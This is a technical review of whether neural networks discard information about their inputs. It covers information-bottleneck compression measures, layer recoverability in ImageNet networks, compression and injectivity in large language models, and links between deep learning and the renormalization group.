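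The new term is low when neither a single feature nor all the features but one reveal much about the answer. The answer then depends on synergy, meaning information available only from all the features together. For example, a network might receive two fair bits as input and make no errors. If the label is the first bit, the complexity is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5 bits. If the label is 1 exactly when the two bits differ, neither bit alone reveals anything about the label, and the complexity is zero. In both cases the output contains one bit of information about the input, so the usual measure, applied to the output, would not distinguish them.

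Westphal and colleagues argue that synergy helps networks generalize. They trained residual networks of 20 to 110 layers, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks with more synergy between image content and random changes to the images, such as crops and flips, had smaller gaps between training and test performance (a correlation of −0.79). In the small networks of the earlier dispute, the new complexity term showed a compression phase with all five activation functions they tried (tanh, ReLU, leaky ReLU, softplus and swish), while the old term showed one only with tanh.

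This does not test the original claim, because the new formula contains no hidden layer. Two networks that always give the same outputs have the same complexity, even if one carries every pixel through to its last hidden layer and the other keeps only the label. Once a network makes no errors, its complexity depends only on the data. The new compression phase may show that a network's answers have come to depend on combinations of inputs, but it can't show what the layers have discarded.

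The results also still depend on the choice of estimator. The main experiments again use binning. When Westphal and colleagues repeated their experiments with two other methods, the compression phase in residual networks disappeared under both. For the five activation functions, one of these methods agreed with binning. The other often showed compression under the old definition as well, and under the new definition it often showed complexity rising again late in training.

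### Nine ImageNet networks

In October 2026, Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of its own input each layer passes on, using nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer computes its output at each position from a small patch of its input, so they could test patches instead of whole images. For each layer, they recorded the output for one patch from each of 40,000 images. They then fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches from these outputs and tested it on patches from 8,000 other images.

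The recoverability score is the share of the variation between patches that the decoder reproduces. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average patch. The score measures how much information a linear decoder can use.

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability in layers whose filters cover more than one position fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. In MobileNetV2 it fell only from 0.99 to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last. Layers whose filters cover a single position and expand it into more numbers lost almost nothing at any depth.

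The most consistent factor was how much a layer had to compress its input. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this with a ratio they call the effective compression. It is the number of independent directions needed to cover 98% of the variation in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of outputs. Four layers in ResNet50 show why this ratio is useful. Each turns patches of 1,152 numbers into 128 outputs.

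| Layer | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second layer's input patches vary in about half as many directions as those of the other layers, so it loses much less. Across architectures, the rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. These figures exclude AlexNet, which has too few layers. Depth was a less reliable predictor. It predicted recoverability even better in VGG16 and GoogLeNet, with correlations of −0.97 and −0.81, but hardly at all in ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, where different types of layer alternate.

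To find out how much of the loss was due to training, the researchers replaced the weights of one layer at a time with random ones and tested that layer on the same patches. They did this for the nine ImageNet networks and four more trained on CIFAR-10 or its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. On average, the trained layers passed on slightly less than random ones in 10 of the 13 networks. The difference ranged from −0.10 in AlexNet to +0.04 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and was nearly zero in ResNet50. Most of the drop with depth therefore doesn't come from what each layer's own weights have learned.

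Training has opposing effects on recoverability that partly cancel out. Spiridonov and colleagues copied one property of the trained weights at a time into a random layer. Copying the directions the weights respond to raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying the relative strengths of those directions lowered it in all 13, and so did making each neuron active as rarely as in the trained layer.

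The random-weight comparison isolates one layer, but training also changes the input that layer receives from earlier ones. In the last layer of VGG16, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. The gap between the two data sets was just as large with random weights in that layer, so it came from the patches that reached the layer. A network with only ten classes to separate may have already simplified its representation by then. If so, high recoverability in a late layer could mean that little detail was left to lose.

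These results come from comparing trained networks with random ones, not from following networks through training, so they don't settle whether networks compress in a second phase. Even when little detail about a single patch can be recovered from one output, the network may still retain that detail, because neighbouring patches overlap and outputs at other positions may preserve it. Residual networks also carry the input around the convolutions and add it to their output.

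Recoverability can also rise when mutual information falls. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated both exactly in a simplified Gaussian model based on four layers of ResNet18. In two of the layers, the trained filters transmitted less information than random filters but gave better reconstructions when there was little noise. The reconstruction score gives most weight to whatever varies most between patches, so a layer could lose a faint or rare detail with hardly any effect on the score.

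## Do large language models lose information about their inputs?

Two results about large language models can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) found that a model spends most of its training compressing its input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different texts almost surely get different representations, so nothing about the text is erased. Conklin's group measured how widely the representations spread, while Nikolaou's group examined whether any two are exactly equal.

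### An estimator for billions of parameters

Conklin and colleagues studied OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers published copies of the weights from many points in training. Sorting every neuron's output into bins, as in the experiments on small tanh networks, would take too much memory at this scale. They used a soft-entropy estimator instead, which works like this for each layer:

1. Run 10,000 samples of web text through the model, each up to 512 tokens long, and collect the vector at every token position.
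2. Scale each vector to length 1, so that only its direction remains.
3. Draw 100 random directions to serve as reference points.
4. Compare each vector with the 100 reference points and convert the similarities into 100 weights that add up to 1. The closest reference points get most of the weight.
5. Average these weights over all positions. This gives a probability distribution over the reference points, whose entropy is high if the vectors point in many different directions.
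6. Repeat step 5 for each label separately, for example using only the positions where the current token is "dog".

The estimated information about the label is the entropy from step 5 minus the average entropy from step 6:

I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x)·H(T|X=x)

The researchers divide the result by log 100, the highest entropy possible with 100 reference points, and average over the layers. The estimate is high if vectors with the same label point in similar directions and vectors with different labels don't.

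Conklin and colleagues use only the current token or the last two, three or four tokens as the label X. The whole text up to the current position would be the ideal label, but most long texts occur only once, which leaves nothing to average over in step 6. Using shorter labels changes only how the vectors are grouped. The target Y is the same number of tokens after the current position. It can include more than the next token because later positions draw on the current vector through attention, so training adjusts that vector to help predict later tokens too. The four-token estimates are noisy because few four-token sequences recur often enough.

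### Expansion, then compression

OLMo2 7B gained information about the following tokens early in training. Once the prediction loss began to level off, its information about the preceding tokens declined slowly for most of training. With single-token labels, the model kept its information about the next token during this decline, but with three- and four-token labels it lost information about both the preceding and following tokens. Conklin and colleagues suggest that long stretches of text before and after a given point are too similar in kind for a model to compress one without the other.

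The two phases also appeared in the 32B version. They appeared in the 7B version with 50 reference points instead of 100 and with two other collections of text. The 1B version completed the first phase but not the second. It oscillated for much of its training and drifted slowly away from the supposed optimum. Conklin and colleagues conclude that a model may need a certain size to compress a given amount of data.

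Their results for Pythia, an older family of models, complicate any rule based on size alone. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Both had seen about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the small OLMo2 model. The researchers think the larger Pythia model was undertrained, and that the smaller one could compress because it had less data to handle than the small OLMo2 model.

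These estimates can fall without the vectors losing information about the whole text. Suppose that early in training the vectors for "bank" all point in roughly the same direction, and later the vectors for river banks and for banks that lend money move apart. The vectors for "bank" then spread over more reference points, so the estimated information about the current token can fall even though the vectors have gained information about the context. A similar change may partly explain the decline, because in the larger OLMo2 models less of the representation encoded the current token, and more encoded its recent context, than in the 1B model. The decline also appeared with four-token labels, but nobody could measure information about the rest of the 512 tokens.

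### How optimal is "optimal"?

Conklin and colleagues report that the larger models approach the information bottleneck (IB) limit. Checking this exactly requires the true IB curve for natural language, but their numerical calculation of a version of it began to fail for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens. They therefore used the straight line I(Y;T) = I(X;T) instead. The true curve never rises above this line because, by the data processing inequality, a representation can't hold more bits about the target than about the input. Their "optimality" score is the ratio I(Y;T)/I(X;T), which equals 1 on the line.

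The true curve can lie well below the line, as they acknowledge. In the earlier Gaussian example, the representations at β = 2 and β = 10 are both optimal, yet they would score 0.66 and 0.42. A model's score can therefore rise simply because the model has moved along the curve towards stronger compression.

Backing off to short contexts also weakens the bound on the ratio. The data processing inequality limits the ratio to 1 when X is the entire input. If X is only the current token, the vector may contain information about the next token that comes from earlier words, so the ratio can in principle exceed 1. Some of the four-token estimates did exceed 1, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to noise. The score is therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring how far any of them is from the optimum.

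### Compression and benchmark scores

The researchers made such a comparison for 47 open models from six families. They correlated several measures with each model's overall score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Measure, from the model's representations | Rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
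| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Ratio of the two ("optimality") | 0.52 |
| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The last measure uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which human raters preferred. It is high if the vectors for preferred and rejected answers point in different directions. The preferred answers in this data set were often the more correct ones, so a model that separates them well may simply be more capable.

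The correlation of 0.52 is evidence that stronger models have a different structure, but it doesn't show that compression made them stronger. Models from the same family share data and training methods, so the 47 models are not independent cases. The link also doesn't hold for every skill, since the optimality score had almost no correlation with the benchmark for following precise instructions (0.07), though preference information had a moderate correlation with it (0.39).

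Yu (2025), in *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, tracked both the prediction loss and an entropy that measures how evenly the representations spread over different directions. During pretraining, the weight changes that would reduce the loss alternated between reducing this entropy and increasing it. This suggests many short cycles, whereas Conklin and colleagues saw two long phases. Yu then tried an intervention, which gives better evidence of cause, by building a training method that switches between learning to predict and compressing. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the method halved the entropy and improved the prediction loss by 4.8%. In a separate experiment on multiplication, it improved generalization to unfamiliar problems by 35%. Deliberate compression can therefore help, at least in small models, although this doesn't show that ordinary training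 works for the same reason.

### Why different texts get different vectors

Nikolaou and colleagues asked when two different texts can produce exactly the same vector at the last token position, which they call a collision. Their theorem applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for language models, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. If the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that any two texts collide is zero after any finite number of training steps.

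In the earlier example of two bits, A and B, each equal to +1 or −1, let the representation be h = A + w·B, where w is a weight. Two of the four possible inputs give the same h only if w is exactly −1, 0 or 1. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equalling any of these values. But if w were 0.000001, inputs that differ only in B would have distinct representations that are almost impossible to tell apart.

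The proof extends this argument to a whole transformer:

- For two different texts, consider the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of all the model's weights. This function is analytic, which means that near any point it equals a power series. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.
- To show that the distance is not zero everywhere, it's enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two texts. If they differ in the last token, the network can pass that token through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position.
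- The vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of texts. Together, their collision sets still have no volume, and random initial weights fall outside them with probability one.
- A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with volume into a set without any. Training therefore doesn't push the weights into a collision set.

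The theorem requires analytic activation functions. GELU and SiLU, which many language models use, are analytic, but ReLU is not because it has a corner at zero. Someone could also build a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

The assumption that matters most in practice is exact arithmetic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) points out that a computer can store only finitely many values for each weight, so strictly speaking the argument about volumes doesn't apply to real training. Activations also have finite precision, which makes collisions unavoidable for long texts. The final vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Specifying a random token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. There are therefore more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible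 vectors, so some of these texts must collide, and the model accepts texts more than thirty times as long. However, nearly all possible texts of this length are meaningless strings of tokens.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether collisions occur with ordinary text. They took 100,000 passages from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and other sources, and compared the last-position vectors of all 5 billion pairs. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last.

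Another search covered the inputs where collisions seemed most likely. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, it started with the ten passages whose vectors were closest, added every possible next token to each, and compared all the results. Again, there were no collisions, among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

Von Strauss ran a similar test on Llama-3 and Qwen models and then rounded the activations. With 8 bits per number there were still no collisions, but with 4 bits a few appeared, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding weights is not the same as rounding activations. Rounding cannot make two vectors identical if it moves each vector by less than half the smallest distance between any two.

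The distances grow with depth mainly because the vectors get longer. Von Strauss found that the distances relative to vector length were roughly constant across layers and over the training of a small GPT-2 model. In longer texts, however, the distance per differing token had shrunk for the pairs that were hardest to separate.

### Recovering the text

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a text from a model's internal vectors. It needs the model itself and the vectors at every position of one layer. The vector at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that vector. It keeps this token and repeats the search at each later position. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million attempts, whereas trying whole texts could take up to 50,000 to the power of 20. The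 algorithm uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

SIPIT recovered every token of 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Ten of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the method does not rely on guessing plausible English. It also made no errors on 10-token prompts in versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, where it tried less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average.

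In an independent study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower search that commits to a token only at the end of each step. It recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer, and 97.5% when they allowed more steps and more candidate tokens. Most failures involved common function words, whose input vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered every prompt in their comparison. Anyone who stores or transmits hidden states should therefore protect them as carefully as the input text.

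But in this kind of recovery, each vector only has to determine one token, because all the earlier tokens are given. The theorem is much stronger, stating that the last vector alone determines the whole text. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the text from that vector to future work.

In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) froze each language model and trained a decoder to reproduce the input text from only the final vector at the last position.

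| Model | Tokens recovered from a 16-token text | Tokens recovered from a 512-token text |
|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 5.6% |

For 512 tokens, even an untrained transformer reached 4.7%, so learning to predict text had made the last vector hardly any easier to read. Weak decoders explain only part of the low scores. When Badger trained a small transformer to store its input instead of predicting text, froze it and trained a new decoder in the same way, the decoder recovered 33.5% of the tokens. When he had trained both parts together, the figure was 43.3%, so the method does miss some information. The scores also count only exact tokens in the right positions, so a decoder that recovered the gist of a passage in other words would score close to zero.

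Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing. They are right that the model does not erase the information, within the limits of precision. But when even a trained decoder recovers only one token in twenty from a vector, most of the text is hard to read from it. For a researcher using a probe, the practical result can be much the same as if the information were missing.

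### Two measures of the same vectors

A small example using the soft-entropy estimator shows how a model can compress without collisions. Suppose there are two reference points and two equally common tokens, "cat" and "dog", and every occurrence of a token has the same vector.

| Point in training | Weights for "cat" | Weights for "dog" | Estimated information | Exact information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
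| Early | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Late | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.03 bits | 1 bit |

The two vectors have moved closer together, so they overlap almost completely when the estimator treats each one as a blurred patch. But they are still different, so a decoder with access to the exact values can always identify which token was present.

The theorem mostly rules out erasure, one of the three senses of "discarded". The estimates of Conklin and colleagues concern another sense, how easily the input can be read, and they apply only to a method that uses the directions of vectors at low resolution. This method would not detect a feature that affects only a vector's length, although a linear probe might find it easily. Neither result shows which information the model uses.

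### A yes-or-no question about a picture

The experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues comes closer to that question, because most of the input is irrelevant to the task. The researchers asked three vision-language models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B) for a one-word answer on whether a picture contained a certain object, such as a blue cylinder. Some pictures were photographs, and the others were computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, so the researchers knew every detail of those scenes.

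As described earlier, linear probes could recover most of these details from the residual stream. The researchers then trained probes on the model's logits, the scores it gives to every token in its vocabulary as a possible next word. They began with the two highest-scoring tokens, which were in practice "yes" and "no", and gradually added more. These are the results on the generated scenes for Qwen3-VL-8B, which like the other two models has between 33 and 41 layers:

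| What the probe could see | Colour of the object in question | Size of that object | Average error in the number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| All spellings of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 65% | 1.67 |
| As many logits as layers | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Twice as many | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| 15 times as many | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
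| No information | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

Details the question didn't ask about are lost very late. The last layer was usually about as informative as the best one, so the layers removed little. The loss came from looking at only a few of the final logits. Details of the object in question could be recovered from fewer logits than details of the background. Photographs gave a similar result. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen's residual stream could tell with 94% accuracy whether there was a person in the picture. The top two logits gave 50%, no better than chance, but several hundred gave 92%.

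Some of the colour results are less surprising than they look, because the question often mentioned the colour. Probes did better on properties that the question mentioned, but they also recovered properties it didn't mention. The residual stream was also an imperfect record. For two of the four kinds of background property, probes on the best layer reached only 56% to 67% in the three models, where chance was 50%.

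Fedzechkina and colleagues also say that the amount of noise they added to a picture can be reliably predicted from the top two logits. This matters because noise made the models switch from "yes" to "no". But in their own results for the generated scenes, using the top two logits reduced the squared error in predicting the noise level only from 1.00 to about 0.78. The models' most compressed output therefore leaves out much of the information that affects the answer, as well as the information that doesn't.

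According to the researchers, the unasked details did not change the probability of answering "yes" or "no". They did affect the scores of other tokens, and they were not especially hard to read. They also remained in the residual stream, where later tokens could use them if the user asked another question. A person who sees only the one-word reply gets at most one bit, but someone who sees more of the scores can learn much more. Many commercial services reveal the top 20 logits. Probes limited to those logits were less accurate but still recovered many details better than chance, in two tasks with as few as 100 training examples.

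### Do models forget what is irrelevant?

Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, explains what "forgetting" means in the paper's title. A model's training data takes up tens of terabytes and its weights only gigabytes, so the model cannot store all of that data. It should keep the information that helps it predict text.

This claim is plausible only because it is about training data. It does not imply that a model loses the details of a text it is processing. A model could forget most of the web pages it trained on and still represent every word of a new prompt. The OLMo2 measurements are of vectors computed from sample texts, so they do not directly show how much of the training data remains in the weights. The collision tests and the picture experiment do not show this directly either.

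The evidence that models forget the input itself is weaker. Training seems to make some information about the last few tokens harder to read from the directions of the vectors, and a decoder can recover little of a long text from a single vector. It is still unclear whether the details that fade are the irrelevant ones. Apart from the preference labels, Conklin and colleagues measured total information about short stretches of text, which can fall even while information about a useless feature rises. To find out whether models discard irrelevant details, researchers would need to track individual features through training and compare those that help prediction to those that don't, as Saxe and colleagues did with the noise inputs of their linear network.

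## What does the renormalization group say a network should discard?

Under the information bottleneck (IB), no detail counts as useless until someone has chosen a target. Physicists who study magnets or fluids usually have one in mind already: they want to predict behaviour at large scales. The renormalization group (RG) is their procedure for finding out which details still matter there. Each round has three steps:

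1. Coarse-grain the system, for example by replacing each block of variables with one, or by dropping some variables and averaging over the values they could have had.
2. Rescale distances, so that neighbours in the coarse system are again one unit apart.
3. Record how the strength of each influence, called a coupling, has changed.

### A chain of spins

The Ising model is a simplified magnet made of spins, each equal to +1 or −1. In one dimension the spins stand in a row, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to

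exp(K·Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁ + h·Σ sᵢ)

The coupling K measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree, and the field h pulls every spin towards +1. If both are zero, each spin is an independent fair coin.

With no field, the correlation between neighbours is tanh K, and between spins two places apart it is tanh² K. Now drop every second spin. This doesn't affect the others, so spins that have just become neighbours still have a correlation of tanh² K. The remaining spins form another Ising chain, with a new coupling K′ that has to produce this correlation:

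tanh K′ = tanh² K

A coupling of 1.00 becomes 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Seen from far enough away, the chain looks like a row of independent coins.

A field behaves differently. Summing over both values of each dropped spin gives

h′ = h + ½ ln[cosh(2K + h)/cosh(2K − h)]

and a slightly different rule for K. The table starts from K = 1 and follows the chain with no field and with a weak field of 0.10.

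| Steps | Original spins per remaining spin | K, no field | K, with field | Field h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

The field almost doubles in the first step because it also acted on the dropped spins, and the field on each remaining spin now includes their influence. The growth stops near 0.69, when the coupling has almost vanished and dropped spins no longer influence their neighbours.

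Dropping spins also erases information. In Apenko (2009), *Information Theory and Renormalization Group Flows*, the loss in one step is the entropy of the dropped variables given the ones that remain. For the chain with no field, this loss is 0.31 bits per dropped spin in the first step, because the neighbours predict the missing value well. It rises to 0.84 bits by the third step.

### RG-relevant, RG-irrelevant and marginal

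A fixed point is a set of couplings that an RG step leaves unchanged. With no field, the chain has two fixed points, one at K = 0, where the spins are independent, and one at infinite K, where they all agree. A small departure from a fixed point is RG-relevant if it grows under repeated steps and RG-irrelevant if it shrinks. It is marginal if, to a first approximation, it does neither.

A small field doubles at every step near infinite K, so it is RG-relevant there. Near K = 0 it hardly changes, so it is marginal, while a small coupling K shrinks to about K² and is RG-irrelevant. So whether an influence is RG-relevant depends partly on the fixed point.

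Systems that differ only in RG-irrelevant couplings flow to the same fixed point, so they behave alike at large scales. Physicists call this universality. It explains why some magnets and fluids, which have little in common microscopically, follow the same laws near their critical points. At a critical point, a system is on the verge of changing phase, and correlations extend over very long distances.

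Couplings, such as the chain's field, describe a whole probability distribution. The value of the 500th spin describes only one configuration drawn from that distribution. To apply this to image classification, we can treat each class as a distribution over images with its own couplings.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, work through a toy version. The distribution of images in a class depends on a series of coefficients: c₀ for the squared brightness, c₁ for its squared gradient (how fast brightness changes from place to place), c₂ for its squared curvature, and so on. Replacing each block of b × b pixels with one suitably rescaled pixel changes the coefficients to

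cᵢ′ = b^(2−2i)·cᵢ

For blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, c₀ grows 64-fold, c₁ stays the same and c₂ shrinks to 1/64. Strictly, c₁ is marginal, though Lin and colleagues count it among the relevant coefficients. A network that only has to distinguish classes by their coarse appearance can ignore all but the first few coefficients. But if two classes differ only in c₂, perhaps because one kind of animal has finer fur, coarse-graining removes most of the difference that the classifier needs.

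### Mehta and Schwab's mapping

The best-known link between RG and deep learning, Mehta and Schwab's *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), concerns restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), which were common in early deep learning. An RBM has a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units u. An energy function E(v,u) gives each combination of values a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,u)). Training adjusts E so that the distribution of the visible units matches that of the data as closely as possible. Researchers can then stack a second RBM on top and train it on the hidden units' values.

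The physicist Leo Kadanoff had developed an approximate form of RG that looks similar. It adds a smaller set of coarse spins u to the original spins v and links them through a function C(v,u). Summing over v then leaves a description of u alone. If the data have the distribution p(v) ∝ e^(−E_data(v)), Mehta and Schwab's mapping is

C(v,u) = E_data(v) − E(v,u)

Kadanoff's method gives each coarse configuration u a weight of Σ_v e^(C(v,u) − E_data(v)). Substituting the mapping turns this into Σ_v e^(−E(v,u)), which is the RBM's weight for u. The coarse spins and the hidden units therefore have the same distribution. If the trace condition, Σ_u e^(C(v,u)) = 1 for every v, also holds, the RBM reproduces the data exactly.

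The mapping is exact, but it is a translation between two sets of formulas. As Mehta and Schwab note, it doesn't depend on the form of the energy function. It therefore holds equally well for a machine whose hidden units capture nothing of interest, so it cannot show that training finds the large-scale structure. Kadanoff's method is designed to preserve the free energy, a single number calculated from the whole distribution, whereas RBM training is meant to match the distribution itself. The mapping covers networks that model unlabelled data, not image classifiers or transformers. Mehta and Schwab say that in classification the task determines what is relevant.

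Their experiment is more suggestive. They trained stacked RBMs on samples from a two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of 40 × 40 spins just above its critical temperature. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of spins, and the blocks grew from layer to layer, as they would under RG. A penalty on the weights encouraged each unit to depend on few spins, but the design did not specify which spins were neighbours. The 25 top units were enough to reconstruct the rough pattern of a sample. In *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019) compared a trained RBM layer with a single RG step and also found important differences.

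### Who decides what matters?

Lin and colleagues object that RG makes sense only once someone has specified which features are of interest. Suppose we know the position and momentum of every particle in a liquid and want to predict whether it will burn someone's finger. Nearly all we need is the temperature, which a very coarse description provides. But nothing in the particle data singles out temperature until we ask about the finger. In physics, the quantities of interest are usually large-scale ones such as average magnetization. Because someone must specify these quantities, Lin and colleagues regard RG as a kind of supervised learning, whereas an RBM trained on unlabelled data is given no target.

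An earlier draft by Lin and Tegmark also made a technical criticism, based on an example in which a coarse-graining preserves the free energy but the model gets the distribution of the data wrong. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in their *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough and said they had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping relies on the stricter trace condition, which the example violates. They attributed the misunderstanding partly to a typo in their original paper, which said "if and only if" where the implication holds in only one direction.

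This answers the technical criticism. Schwab and Mehta declined to comment on the draft's other claims about RG and neural networks, and in the final version Lin and colleagues also argued that the trace condition is too weak. Any two systems that don't interact satisfy it, so one could count as a renormalized version of the other even if they were unrelated. The condition ensures that adding hidden units doesn't change the description of the data, but it doesn't require those units to contain any information about the data.

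Lin and colleagues allow for a broader version of RG that replaces the change of scale with some other transformation. They doubt that the name matters much and think the important question is whether ideas such as fixed points lead to concrete insights about learning algorithms.

### A flow through the layers

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin treat each layer as one renormalization step and follow the statistics of the activations instead of the couplings of the data. They call this "representation group flow". They begin with an untrained network, whose weights are random. If the network is very wide, its activations are nearly Gaussian, so it is enough to track their typical size and how similar they are for different inputs.

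In a wide ReLU network without biases, where each neuron has n inputs and its weights have variance w/n, each layer multiplies the average squared activation by w/2. The average stays constant at w = 2, but at w = 1.8 it falls by 10% per layer, leaving about 0.5% after 50 layers. Networks therefore have to start close to a critical setting for signals to survive many layers. Roberts and colleagues sort activation functions into universality classes by how signals change with depth near this setting, and they place ReLU and tanh in different classes.

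Even at w = 2, different inputs become more alike. If two inputs start at right angles, the correlation between their signals rises from 0 to 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 over the next three layers. Random layers alone make the difference between inputs harder to detect under noise. The rate depends only on the angle between the inputs, not on whether their difference will matter for the task.

In a network of finite width, the activations also depart from a Gaussian distribution, by an amount that grows with the ratio of depth to width. In the book's analysis, these departures allow training to change the representations, which would stay essentially the same in an infinitely wide network. The flow is a good guide to which networks can be trained, but at the start of training it contains no information about which features the task requires.

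### Letting distant surroundings choose

Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, found a way to supply RG with a target that comes from the system itself. In the notation of the information bottleneck:

- X is a small block of the system.
- Y is everything beyond a buffer zone around the block.
- T is a fixed number of coarse variables computed from X, chosen to make I(T;Y) as large as possible.

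The buffer is essential because, without it, the objective would also reward T for capturing correlations between the block and its immediate neighbours, which may disappear a few sites further on.

Their algorithm replaced a block of four spins in the two-dimensional Ising model with a single coarse spin, and it found the standard solution, in which the coarse spin follows the majority. By repeating the procedure, they recovered the RG flow. Systems that started below the critical temperature became more ordered, and systems that started above it became disordered. The flow located the critical temperature to within 1%.

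The dimer model, in which dominoes cover a grid so that each site belongs to exactly one domino, was a harder test. The right large-scale variables are quantities that behave like electric fields, rather than the dominoes themselves. Physicists had already derived these quantities mathematically, and the algorithm found them from samples alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then added pairs of spins that were strongly linked to each other but independent of everything else. The pairs formed a pronounced, regular pattern, but the algorithm gave them no weight because they carried no information about distant parts of the system.

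An RBM trained in the usual way on the dimer data learned quite different patterns. Koch-Janusz and Ringel concluded that standard RBMs do not generally perform RG, contrary to Mehta and Schwab's suggestion. The reason is that an RBM has to reproduce its data, so modelling any strong pattern improves its fit, even a local one such as the added spin pairs.

Physicists also want the coarse description to be simple, which the information bottleneck does not require. If each step makes the coarse spins interact over longer distances or in larger groups, the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the original interactions have a finite range and T keeps all the information that the block had about its distant surroundings, coarse-graining does not increase that range.

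A handful of coarse variables usually can't hold all that information. Lenggenhager and colleagues therefore tested imperfect rules on the Ising chain, replacing each pair of spins with one. Keeping one spin and dropping the other retained the most information about the surroundings and left only interactions between neighbours. A majority vote retained the least. When the two spins disagree, the vote ties, and a single coarse spin has no third value to record the tie. In two dimensions, the majority rule is better, while dropping spins immediately creates long-range interactions. The best way to discard detail thus depends on the system, even when the goal is always to keep information about the distant surroundings.

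### When the two meanings of relevance agree

In *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020), Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues proved a direct connection between RG-relevance and the information bottleneck. They considered a system with short-range interactions, at a critical point, on the surface of a long cylinder. X and Y are two sections of the cylinder, separated by a buffer of length d.

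At a critical point, each large-scale quantity has a scaling dimension Δ, which sets how fast its correlations fade with distance. The lower Δ is, the more RG-relevant the quantity. Gordon and colleagues showed that when the buffer is much longer than the cylinder's circumference L, the best T depends on the block only through the quantity with the lowest Δ. T remains empty until β reaches approximately

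e^(4πΔ·d/L)

This threshold has the same form as the Gaussian bottleneck's threshold, 1/ρ², with ρ replaced by the correlation that remains across the buffer.

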